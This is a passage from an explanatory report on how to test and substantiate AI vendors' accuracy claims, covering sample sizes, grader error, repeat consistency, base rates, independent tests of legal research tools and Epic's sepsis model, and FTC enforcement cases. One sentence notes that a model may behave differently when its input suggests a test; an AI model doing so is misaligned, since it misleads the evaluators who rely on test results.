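### Small groups and severe errors

A large test can still contain very few cases like a particular buyer's. If 2% of a vendor's traffic is in Portuguese, a random sample of 3,000 invoices will include about 60 Portuguese ones, and 60 clean results support only a claim of "under 5%". A vendor that wants to claim "under 1%" for each of ten languages needs at least 299 invoices in each. Even then, if the true error rate were 1% in all ten, there would be a 40% chance that at least one language passed by luck. To keep that risk to 5%, the vendor needs 528 clean invoices per language, or 5,280 in all.

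Severe errors cause the same difficulty because they are usually a small share of all errors. In the invented claim for the invoice reader, two of the 3,000 unchecked invoices (0.07%) had a wrong total or bank account, but the upper bound on the rate is 0.21%. The buyer expected about six such errors a month and should be prepared for about 18.

A vendor can test fewer cases if it tests where it expects severe errors to occur. Suppose that wrong bank accounts arise only when a supplier has changed its bank, which is true of 1% of invoices. If the product is tested on 299 of those invoices and reads them all correctly, its error rate on them is under 1%, so wrong bank accounts affect fewer than one in 10,000 invoices overall. A random sample would need 29,956 invoices, with no wrong bank accounts, to support the same figure. This method works only if the vendor is right about where the errors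 arise, so the vendor should publish that assumption with the result.

A vendor that advertises a combined success rate for an agent and its human reviewers would have to test the reviewers too. *READY or Not* (2026) estimates such a rate on 375 test cases. It calculates an exact bound for the cases that the agent handled alone, but only assumes a success rate for the reviewers. The sample is also modest. Even if the agent had handled all 375 cases alone without an error, the upper bound on its error rate would have been 0.8%.

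### When the grader is wrong

AI models increasingly grade the outputs in large tests. If the grader misses errors, a test with no flagged errors supports a weaker claim. Suppose the grader catches only half of all errors. Then 299 cases with none flagged would support a claim that the rate of flagged errors is under 1%, but the actual error rate could be nearly 2%. To claim an actual error rate under 1%, the vendor would need 598 cases with no flagged errors. A model that grades its own outputs, or those of a closely related model, may well miss the kinds of errors it makes itself.

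False alarms have the opposite effect. If a product is wrong in 0.5% of cases, and the grader catches 80% of errors but also rejects 1% of correct outputs, the measured error rate is about 1.4%. Most of that comes from the grader. A tester who knows both of the grader's error rates can work back to the true figure:

True error rate = (measured rate − false alarm rate) / (share of errors caught − false alarm rate)

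Estimating the share of errors a grader catches takes a lot of work when errors are rare. If a product is wrong in 1% of cases, people would have to check about 5,000 outputs to find 50 real errors to test the grader on. The vendor can plant artificial errors instead, but these may be easier to spot than real ones.

The international guide tells testers to compare automated grading with human judgement on a representative sample. The comparison needs a measure that corrects for chance, because if 2% of outputs are wrong, a grader that approves everything agrees with a careful person 98% of the time. Caban surveyed 55 papers on testing agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure. He proposes a minimum Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80 for scoring that decides whether a product goes into use. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

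Mistakes in the answer key can also limit what a test shows. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in their customer-service benchmark because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Measured accuracy was significantly higher on the clean tasks. If 1% of an answer key is wrong, a perfect product will appear to have a 1% error rate, and testing more cases will only make the tester more confident in the wrong figure.

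### Repeat consistency

Rabanser and colleagues had turned off the adjustable randomness wherever a model allowed it, so they attribute the inconsistency they found between runs to causes such as rounding in the hardware and the changing load on servers. Repeat consistency is the chance that a product succeeds every time when the same task is run several times. Researchers write it as pass^k, where k is the number of runs. For a single task with success rate p, and independent runs, it is p^k. Over many tasks it is the average of those powers:

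pass^k = average over tasks of (success rate on the task)^k

Raising a product's overall success rate to the power k gives its chance of succeeding k times in a row on the same task only if every task has the same success rate. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a financial company whose refund agent succeeds in 72% of single runs. If the agent has a 72% chance on every task, its chance of five successes in a row is 19%. If it always succeeds on 72% of tasks and always fails on the rest, that chance is 72%.

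When success rates differ between tasks, the power rule always underestimates repeat consistency. Milletarì and Kundu's agent averages 35%, so the rule gives 0.5% for five runs. The correct figure is 8.2%, almost all of it from the tasks on which the agent succeeds 80% of the time. The 0.5% is instead the agent's chance of completing five different tasks, each drawn at random. A buyer planning for a day's mixed work should therefore use the overall rate, while one who will submit the same kind of request every morning should ask for repeat consistency.

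In an example NIST gives from real tests, a set of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. The models answered each question more consistently on the table problems, and more of the variation there was between questions.

Testing a product only a few times per task can make it look more consistent than it is. Suppose it succeeds in four of five runs of a task. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), which also runs each task five times, would estimate the chance of three successes in a row as 0.8³, or 51%. But only four of the ten possible sets of three runs contain no failure, which gives an unbiased estimate of 40%. The measure used by Rabanser and colleagues also tends to overstate consistency when there are few runs. A product with an 80% chance of success on every task has a true consistency of 0.36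 on their scale, but would score about 0.49 on average with five runs per task.

Buyers should also ask which failures the tester counted. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* leaves out runs that failed because of infrastructure, such as a crashed test machine, to measure the agent alone. That is sensible for research, but a crash that leaves an invoice unread is still a failure for the customer.

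Consistency also depends on the kind of task. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each task in a set of multi-stage analysis tasks. On one group of tasks, 11 of 13 agents never got a task right on all three attempts, and the best agent did so on 11% of them. On another group, GPT-6 Astra was right all three times on every task it solved at least once. Claude Sonnet 5 was more consistent on that second group than on a third, while GLM-5.3-Flash was more consistent on the third. A vendor therefore can't apply a consistency figure from one job to another. After an update, the most efficient way to get a new figure is to run both versions on the same tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares settings this way, using a test based on the tasks that change from consistently solved to not consistently solved, or the reverse.

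### Many small chances of error

If a product is 99% accurate on each field and its errors are independent, it gets only about 90% of invoices fully right (0.99^10), even when each invoice has just ten fields. To get 99% of them fully right, it would need 99.9% accuracy per field.

A vendor that tested each field separately would therefore need about 2,995 error-free cases per field to support a claim of 99% for whole invoices. If it tested whole invoices instead, 299 error-free ones would be enough, and it would need no assumption about how errors cluster. Similarly, an agent that takes 50 independent steps, each with a 99% chance of success, would finish about 61% of its tasks. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes, so that estimate may be too low, but a test of whole tasks includes the effect of those repairs.

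### Base rates

Most of the flags in the earlier fraud example were false because only 1% of the invoices were fraudulent. The share of flags that are false falls as positive cases become more common, but it can still be large. Suppose a detector of AI-written text has a sensitivity and a specificity of 98%, and a college gives it 1,000 essays, 50 of them written by AI. The detector flags 49 of the 50 AI-written essays and 19 of the 950 written by people, so 19 of its 68 flags, or about 28%, are false.

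A vendor can conveniently measure both rates by testing its detector on equal numbers of human and AI texts. In that test, 98% of alarms would be right. The vendor could truthfully publish this figure, but 19 students at the college in the example would still be wrongly accused. A claim about the accuracy of alarms should therefore state the share of positive cases in the test. If the vendor also gives the sensitivity and specificity, a buyer can recalculate the figure with its own share.

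For 98% of the college's alarms to be right, the detector would have to flag no more than about one honest essay in 1,000. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* calculates that a test for that target needs 2,995 human-written documents with no false alarms. It warns that several documents by the same author may not count as independent. Measuring sensitivity also requires enough AI-written texts. If a random sample of 1,000 essays included 50 written by AI and the detector missed one of them, its measured sensitivity would be 98%, but the upper bound on its miss rate would be 9%.

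### Claims that testing before sale cannot establish

A vendor can support a claimed error rate of "under 1%" for one version of a product on a common task with a few weeks of work at most. "Under 0.1%" takes several thousand cases, which is feasible for a vendor that already handles customers' documents and can get permission to use them. Much lower rates soon become impractical to test. Pieces Technologies advertised a rate of under one in 100,000 for its hospital software. Checking the 300,000 cases needed to support that claim would take one person about 14 years at five minutes a case, and a single error would raise the number needed to about 474,000. An AI grader could do most of the checking, but the vendor would then have to show how many severe errors the grader misses.

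No test can establish that a product never makes a certain error. In one experiment from *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026), researchers sampled a model's outputs and found none that were harmful. The standard method then gave a lower bound of zero on the probability of a harmful output, so the researchers could not tell from the sample whether such outputs were rare or impossible.

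Other industries make claims about very rare failures without relying on trial runs alone. Rabanser and colleagues cite a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. To support that by the rule of three, a single aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years without a catastrophic error. Aviation and nuclear engineers analyse how each part can fail and build in safe modes. An AI vendor can do something similar for some errors. If ordinary software blocks every payment to an account that isn't on the buyer's approved list, the vendor can claim a very low rate of payments to unapproved accounts even if the AI often misreads account numbers. The vendor would need evidence that the block works and is hard to bypass.

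Testing before sale also can't cover conditions that don't exist yet. Suppliers change their layouts, fraudsters adapt to whatever the detector catches, and model developers replace the underlying model. The international guide adds that a model may behave differently when something in its input suggests a test. A March 2026 NIST report on monitoring AI systems in use describes evaluation before deployment as valuable but identifies a growing need for monitoring in real settings. A buyer with 10,000 invoices a month would accumulate 300,000 cases in two and a half years, far more than most vendors could check before a sale. Its staff would notice only some of the errors, though, so a vendor can't calculate an error rate from complaints unless someone also checks a random sample of the invoices nobody complained about.

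## How vendors' claims fared in independent tests

Few buyers can test a product on several hundred cases themselves, but university researchers, hospitals and testing companies have done so for some products already on sale. Sometimes they could compare their results with the vendor's figure or promise. The best-documented dispute is about legal research software.

### The Stanford test of legal research tools

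In 2023 and early 2024, the two companies that dominate American legal research, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, launched AI tools. LexisNexis promised that the linked citations in Lexis+ AI were "hallucination-free". Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said it avoided hallucinations "by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw", and one of its executives said its technique reduced them "to nearly zero". Both companies used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a legal database and a language model writes an answer from the documents found.

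In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale asked these tools 202 questions. They registered the questions before running them, so they couldn't select the ones that caused errors. Eighty were general legal questions, 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers graded every answer by hand, counting it as hallucinated if it included a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it, and as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no sources.

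| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

With 202 questions, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way on Lexis+ AI's 17% and 6 or 7 on Westlaw's 33%. Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each had more chances to contain an error. If errors were equally common per word, the extra length alone would raise a 17% rate to about 26%, which would account for roughly half of the difference between the two products.

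LexisNexis may have kept its promise as worded, because the links led to real documents. By that standard, Magesh and colleagues point out, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would also be hallucination-free. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it linked to a real case.

Searching a good database didn't prevent the model from misreading what it found. In the 2025 journal version, Magesh and colleagues attribute 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations at least partly to reasoning errors, such as treating a defendant's statement as the court's ruling. The share for Lexis+ AI was 28%, and its most common problem was finding the wrong documents.

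### The dispute over the product and the definition

For the first version of the study, in May 2024, the researchers tested Ask Practical Law AI instead of Westlaw's main AI tool. Ask Practical Law AI draws only on Thomson Reuters' guides, checklists and articles. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the main tool. In *AI on Trial*, Thomson Reuters replied that it had designed the Practical Law tool to decline questions outside the tool's own content. It also said that it saw the paper shortly before publication and then provided the right product. The researchers say they got access only after publication.

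Thomson Reuters was right that the original comparison was unfair, because it tested the company's Practical Law tool, which was the wrong product for the task. But when researchers tested the intended product in late May, it hallucinated about twice as often as the Practical Law tool. It also gave about twice as many accurate answers, because it attempted far more of the questions. LexisNexis had meanwhile publicised the original comparison in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*.

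Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management, responded to the new results in a post for Thomson Reuters. He put the tool's accuracy at approximately 90% "based on how our customers use it" and said the study included types of questions the company rarely or never saw. Thomson Reuters had tested the tool on hundreds of real research questions, with two lawyers grading each answer and a third settling disagreements. Dahn did not publish the questions or say what counted as inaccurate.

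Thomson Reuters' definition of a wrong answer could account for much of the gap between 90% and 42%. If the company counted hallucinated answers as wrong but not incomplete ones, the comparable Stanford result would be 67%. Easier questions, different graders and chance would then have to explain the other 23 points. Easier questions are a plausible explanation, but the Stanford researchers found high hallucination rates on general research questions as well as on trickier ones. Nobody outside Thomson Reuters can tell how much of the remaining gap the mix of questions explains without seeing the company's test set.

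LexisNexis objected to the definition too. Jeffrey Pfeifer, its chief product officer, told LawNext that the researchers had taken a wider view of hallucination and that the company's own analysis found a much lower rate. He added that a new version, released in late April 2024, addressed many of the problems. The researchers had finished testing Lexis+ AI on April 22, so their results don't cover that version.

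### Legal AI tests since 2024

Later tests have covered newer products, but testers have had less control over which results become public. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) put 200 questions from law firms to three specialist legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing which product had written them. The specialist tools scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. For citing relevant and valid sources, the specialist tools scored an average of 6 points higher than ChatGPT. A control group of lawyers working without generative AI scored lower than all four products on every criterion, so an error rate near 20% may be no worse than that of lawyers working without these tools.

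Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters appears in those results. Vals AI, which counts at least one participant as a customer, tests products only with the vendor's consent and lets vendors withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. LawNext's *Legal AI Tools Show Promise in First-of-Its-Kind Benchmark Study* (2025) reports that LexisNexis withdrew from most of an earlier Vals study after the report was written. Harvey, which did not withdraw, scored 94.8% on that study's questions about documents.

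Thomson Reuters has since published a test of its newer product, CoCounsel Legal, on 50 tasks that would each take a lawyer about six hours. In *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, Alexander (2026) reports that experienced lawyers preferred CoCounsel's answer to the expert-written one on nearly 40% of the tasks. Alexander, who runs AI reliability for CoCounsel, warns that a single accuracy score can hide real cases cited for claims they don't support. Magesh and colleagues (2024) included such citations in their wider definition of error. But Alexander gives no error rate, and even 50 tasks without a serious error would support only a claim that the serious error rate is under 6%.

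Courts continue to find errors in documents written with these tools. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) describes an April 2026 decision in which a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. These counts include matters involving general chatbots and rise as more people use AI, so they can't show whether any one product has become more or less reliable.

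Citation-checking software is still an imperfect remedy. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked five models to find them. GPT-5, a 2025 model, found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score, which combines that figure with the share of its flags that were correct, was only 55.0%. This implies that about 59% of its flags were false alarms, each of which a lawyer would have to look up.

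*From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that studies of legal AI appear slowly and measure different tasks, so a firm choosing between Lexis and Westlaw today can't simply update the 2024 figures with a later study.

### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model in 2018 to predict which hospital patients would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Outside researchers who tested the model reported in 2021 that it was poor at separating patients who would develop sepsis from those who wouldn't, and several later studies found the same. One cause may have been that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so a warning based on that order may come too late to help.

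Epic released a second version in 2022, and this time independent testing supported its figures. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three hospital sites. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reported an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 across 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The first version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients.

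Epic's figure was accurate, but hospitals could learn little from it about how many false alarms to expect. The researchers set the alert level at each site so that the model would catch 60% of the sepsis cases it could score.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to trigger an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Visits with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
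| Flagged visits that involved sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

At every site, at least 74% of flagged visits were false alarms. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but a smaller share of its flags were correct than Oregon's because sepsis was rarer at MetroHealth. If MetroHealth had had Oregon's sepsis rate and kept its own false positive rate, about half of its flags would have been correct.

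The last row of the table also matters. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all cases.

All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own past patients, so the result doesn't apply to hospitals that skip that step. Epic's newer figures also don't apply to the first version of the model, which more than 100 organisations were still using in August 2025.

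### Why claimed and tested figures differ

A vendor's figure and an outsider's may differ because they were measured on different cases, even if both are correct. Epic's second model did better at hospitals where more patients arrived with sepsis already developing, and worse at specialist centres with more complicated patients. Its AUROC varied more between the four health systems than between the three sites Epic had used.

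Definitions of error vary even within a company. Dahn's remark that hallucinations had fallen to "nearly zero" referred to invented cases and statutes, as the full quotation in LawNext shows, while another Thomson Reuters executive defined hallucinations as plausible answers that are completely false. Results also depend on what is counted. At Michigan, Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.82 when the researchers counted each hospital visit once, but 0.75 when they judged every prediction by whether sepsis followed within four hours.

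A product that gives each case a score needs a threshold for raising an alert. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more cases. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of the cases the model could score, and would have caught fewer at Emory's threshold of 37. A vendor could quote the detection rate at a low threshold and the false-alarm rate at a high one, and both figures would be true even though no customer could get them together.

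Products also change faster than researchers can test them. The Stanford study appeared in a journal about a year after the tests. By then, LexisNexis had replaced the tested version. A new version may well be better, as Epic's was, but a vendor can't assume so. *Commit or Abstain?* cites research on eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of false citations didn't fall consistently, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. A vendor that dismisses an outside test because it has updated the product should also stop quoting its own figures from before the update.

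### Why these cases don't give a general failure rate

Researchers have limited time, so they tend to test claims they doubt. Magesh and colleagues chose their products partly because the vendors had promised so much, and wrote difficult questions to see whether retrieval had solved hallucination. They say their figures do not estimate the error rate in lawyers' everyday use. Surprising failures are also easier to publish than confirmations. A regulator has a reason to pursue Workado, whose detector of AI-written text scored 53% in testing against an advertised 98%, but little reason to announce that another vendor's figure was correct.

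Published tests can make overstated claims look much more common than they are if researchers are more likely to test the vendors that make them. Suppose that 20 of 100 vendors overstate their accuracy, and researchers test ten of those 20 but only five of the other 80. Two thirds of the published tests would find an overstatement, although only a fifth of vendors had made one.

Vendors' control over access has the opposite effect, because a company that can refuse a test or withdraw its results, as the Vals studies allow, will tend to keep bad results out of sight. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so a buyer can't infer from these tests how likely the next vendor's figure is to be wrong. But the tests are enough to refute an absolute promise, because a single invented case disproves "does not make up facts" however the researchers chose their questions.

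Whole-market surveys avoid the bias that comes from choosing which products to study, but so far they have counted studies instead of checking claims. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for peer-reviewed papers on 173 radiology AI products certified for sale in Europe. By March 2023, 66% had at least one, up from 36% of 100 products in 2020. For 31% of the products, at least one paper went beyond accuracy to effects on doctors' decisions, patients or costs. Only 45% of the 421 newer papers were independent of the vendor. The survey is now more than three years out of date, and Antonissen and colleagues mention two large breast-screening studies that came too late to be included.

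A published paper doesn't mean that the vendor's advertised figure is accurate, and a product with no papers may still work well. European law requires clinical evidence before certification, but that evidence isn't public. To estimate how often vendors' figures are accurate, researchers would have to draw products at random from a register like the one Antonissen and colleagues used, test each against its advertised claim, and publish every result. They would also need access that vendors couldn't withdraw after seeing the scores.

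## What consumer protection law requires

American advertising law requires a company to have evidence for an objective claim before publishing it, whereas outside researchers usually test an AI product months or years after customers have started paying for it. A company with no evidence breaks the law even if the claim later proves true. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces this rule under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC has brought several cases over claims about what AI products can do. Nearly all ended in settlements, so courts have said little about how much evidence a company needs to support an accuracy figure.

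### What a reasonable buyer understands

The FTC starts with what a reasonable buyer would take a claim to mean, even if the vendor meant something else. Under its 1983 policy on deception, the agency interprets an advertisement aimed at a particular group, such as hospital managers, as a reasonable member of that group would. If reasonable buyers understand a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the vendor is liable for the false one. The vendor of the hypothetical invoice reader may have counted fields to arrive at "99% accurate", but if many buyers think it counted invoices, it needs evidence for invoices too.

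The FTC has taken a similar view of "up to". In 2012 it settled with five sellers of replacement windows that had promised savings of "up to" some percentage on energy bills. Its orders allowed such a claim only if all or almost all customers were likely to save the maximum. A vendor such as Rossum, which advertises "up to 98% accuracy", would therefore take a risk by relying on the literal meaning of "up to".

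A vendor can also imply a claim, for instance by printing a model's exam score next to a description of the buyer's task. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, explains that the FTC can rely on its own reading only where the implied claim is reasonably clear from the advertisement. Otherwise it needs evidence of how consumers understand the advertisement, such as a survey or a copy test, in which researchers show people the advertisement and ask what they think it means. Little evidence of that kind exists for benchmark scores, so the FTC might well have to commission some before suing over a claim implied by one.

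Vendors don't need evidence for puffery, which is vague or obviously exaggerated praise that reasonable people don't take literally. Sayyed classes slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket" as puffery. By contrast, "99% accurate", "hallucination-free" and "more accurate than human scribes" are objective claims, because a tester could show them to be false. LexisNexis replaced "Hallucination-Free" in a blog title with "Trustworthy", which is much closer to puffery.

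The distinction gives vendors a reason to be vague. A company that replaces a weakly supported number with an adjective may no longer have to prove anything, and its customers learn less. But context can make an adjective a claim that needs proof. If a vendor prints "highly accurate" above a chart of test results, many buyers will expect the results to support it.

### Evidence before the claim

The FTC's policy statement on advertising substantiation (1984) treats an objective claim as deceptive if the company has no reasonable basis for it. Such a claim implies that the company has a reasonable basis, and people would rely on the claim less if they knew it had none. The company therefore misleads them about its evidence, even if the claim is true.

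An advertisement's wording can determine how much evidence the vendor needs. A company that writes "tests prove" or "studies show" must have at least the proof it advertises. A vendor that claims "Independent tests prove 99% accuracy" therefore needs independent tests, and a careful internal test would not be enough. An advertisement can also imply a level of proof. A figure as precise as 98.3% suggests that somebody measured it. If buyers understand it that way, the vendor needs a measurement of the advertised job and can't rely on customer satisfaction or an engineer's opinion. The FTC hasn't announced this as a rule for AI products, but it follows fairly directly from the 1984 policy.

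When an advertisement neither states nor implies a level of proof, the FTC weighs six factors, known as the Pfizer factors after a 1972 case, to decide what counts as a reasonable basis for a claim. The table applies them to the hypothetical invoice reader and to a claim like the one Pieces Technologies made about its hospital software.

| Factor | Invoice reader: "under 1% of invoices wrong" | Hospital summaries: "under one severe error in 100,000" |
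|---|---|---|
| Type of claim | A number that a buyer could check with a trial | A number too low for any hospital to check |
| Product | Office software | Software that doctors use in treating patients |
| Consequences if false | Wrong payments, some of them recoverable | Possible injury to patients |
| Benefits if true | Less work for clerks | Less paperwork for doctors |
| Cost of the evidence | About 25 hours of checking | About 14 years of checking |
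| What experts would think reasonable | Fresh, representative cases and a stated margin of error | The same, with doctors judging severity |

Hospital software that summarises records would need stronger evidence than the invoice reader, because of the type of product and the consequences of error. For health, safety and efficacy claims, the FTC (2016) has generally required "competent and reliable scientific evidence", which has usually meant human clinical trials when the claim is to treat or prevent a disease. The hospital software doesn't claim to treat anyone, so it may not need a trial.

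The cost of evidence is a reason to require less of it, but a weak one when the vendor chose the number itself. A company that can't afford to check 300,000 summaries can advertise "under 1%" instead. Cost deserves more weight when a truthful claim would help buyers but would be expensive for anyone to test, such as a claim about how well a transcription tool handles a rare dialect. If the FTC demanded too much evidence for such claims, vendors with good products might not make them.

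AI evaluators, whose expert opinion should settle how much testing is enough, agree more on how to test than on how many cases to use, and the international guide to AI evaluation sets no minimum. A vendor could follow good practice in every other respect and still not know whether the FTC would accept 300 test cases or want 3,000.

The timing requirement is stricter, because a vendor must have its evidence before it makes the claim. Suppose a vendor advertises 99% accuracy in January without any testing, then measures 99.2% in its first test in March. It still broke the law from January to March. The FTC may consider the later result when it decides whether to bring a case or how broad an order should be, and it says a complaint is often inappropriate if the evidence proves the claim true. But it won't delay action while a company creates evidence. If the March test had shown 80%, the FTC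 could have charged the vendor with making a false claim as well as an unsupported one.

### The Workado case

Workado, an Arizona company, based its accuracy claim on a test of a different task from the one it advertised. From November 2022 to June 2024, it advertised that its AI Content Detector could tell with 98% accuracy, or 98.3% in some versions of the claim, whether a person or an AI program had written a text. It marketed the detector mainly to advertisers, marketers, students and other writers, and for about a year sold unlimited use for $49 a month. It told them the detector had been trained on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries.

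According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado used a model it hadn't built or trained. Students in Norway had posted it on a public website after writing an undergraduate thesis about detecting machine-written academic text. They had trained it on equal numbers of research abstracts by people and by ChatGPT, but not on blog posts or on anything written by GPT-4, Claude or Bard, all of which Workado named in its advertisements.

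The 98.3% came from the students' tests on academic text. They had also published results for other kinds of text, where their best accuracy was 74.5%. On non-academic text, the model recognised AI-written passages only 53.2% of the time. Workado did not itself test the model on the marketing copy and other plain prose that its customers would submit.

When the FTC announced the case in April 2025, it described 53% as the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content and compared the product to a coin toss. In the complaint, however, 53.2% is the detector's sensitivity, the share of AI-written texts that it caught. If the students' non-academic test contained equal numbers of human and AI texts, and both published figures came from the same run, the specificity follows:

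(53.2% + specificity) / 2 = 74.5%, so specificity = 95.8%

A coin toss would mislabel half of all human writers' work as AI-written, whereas this detector would have mislabeled about 4%. Workado's claim is still unsupported after the correction, because 74.5% is also far below 98%. Sensitivity was also the more important figure for a marketer who wanted to know whether other people's detectors would catch AI-written copy. But the FTC's announcement gave a percentage and misstated what it counted, which is the same kind of mistake the FTC should be discouraging in advertisements.

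Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC finalized the order in August 2025. The company paid nothing, but it had to email its subscribers about the case, and each future violation of the order could cost it up to $53,088.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025), in the version published for comment, forbids Workado to make claims about how well its detectors work without "competent and reliable evidence". The order defines this as tests or other expert evidence that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods that the profession generally accepts as accurate. Where the experts in the field would expect scientific evidence, Workado must have that. Its evidence must also be sufficient in quality, quantity and timeliness when set against everything else known on the subject. Workado must keep the data and documents behind each test,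 including records of:

- why it chose its methods and measures;
- where the test data came from, and the mix of human and AI texts;
- how it prepared the test data, and how this differed from the training data;
- what it did to keep training texts out of the test;
- why the test data suit the way customers will use the product;
- the statistical analysis, including tables that count each kind of right and wrong answer.

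It must also keep any test, study or complaint that casts doubt on its claims. This is the closest the FTC has come to specifying what evidence an AI accuracy figure needs. Workado's original claim would have failed on the fifth item alone. The tables in the sixth item would show whether the 53% figure was accuracy or sensitivity.

The FTC's order requires Workado to hold timely evidence each time it repeats a claim. CyberScoop's *Workado settles with FTC over allegations it inflated its AI detectors' capabilities* interprets this as requiring a new test each time, but the wording is a little looser. Last month's test would probably be enough if neither the detector nor the leading AI writing programs had changed. Those programs change every few months, so Workado would still have to test often.

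The order binds only Workado and sets no minimum number of test cases. It relies on the accepted standards of the field, which Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) describes as still developing. If AI evaluators commonly accept small or unrepresentative tests, a vendor can argue that such tests are enough.

### Other claims about what AI can do

IntelliVision advertised that its facial recognition software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and no racial or gender bias. In December 2024, the FTC alleged that the software was not among the top 100 algorithms in NIST's public tests, and that its error rates varied with people's sex and region of birth. IntelliVision also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces. According to the FTC, it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them. Comparisons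 with rivals are much easier to check when a public, independent test exists, but few other kinds of AI product have one.

Evolv sells AI-powered scanners that schools and stadiums use to find weapons. The FTC alleged in November 2024 that the company had falsely claimed the scanners would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. In one school, a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that a student later used in a stabbing. When the school raised the scanner's sensitivity, about half of its alarms were false, according to the complaint. The school did not get both of the results Evolv had promised at either setting. Evolv agreed to let some schools cancel their contracts and to stop making unsupported claims about detection.

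DoNotPay called its chatbot "the world's first robot lawyer" and told people that they could use it to produce valid legal documents. The second claim makes the first harder to dismiss as puffery. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and had employed no lawyers to check its work. The company paid $193,000 and agreed not to claim, without evidence, that its service equals a real lawyer. A vendor that compares its product with a profession therefore needs a more expensive test than one that reports an error rate, because it has to measure the professionals' performance too.

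Texas brought the case that comes closest to addressing a task-level error rate. Pieces Technologies had told hospitals that severe hallucinations occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 of the clinical summaries its software wrote. The state's attorney general concluded in September 2024 that the figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. Under the settlement, the company must either explain what any such figure means and how it was calculated, or have an independent auditor assess the claim. An explanation tells a hospital what the figure measures but doesn't establish that it is accurate, so an audit would be more useful to a hospital that can't run a large test itself.

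The advertising industry also polices itself through the National Advertising Division, which reviews advertisements and recommends changes. Companies don't have to make these changes but usually do. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, lists recurring problems the Division has found, including demonstrations of performance that the product can't deliver consistently and productivity claims that rest on users' perceptions. In 2025 the Division reviewed Microsoft's claim that 67% to 75% of users of its Copilot assistant said they were more productive. It found that the survey showed people felt more productive but didn't show that they were, and recommended that Microsoft drop or change the claim. By the same reasoning, customers' reports of saving an hour or two a day on clinical notes are weak support for an objective claim about time saved.

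### Earnings claims and business buyers

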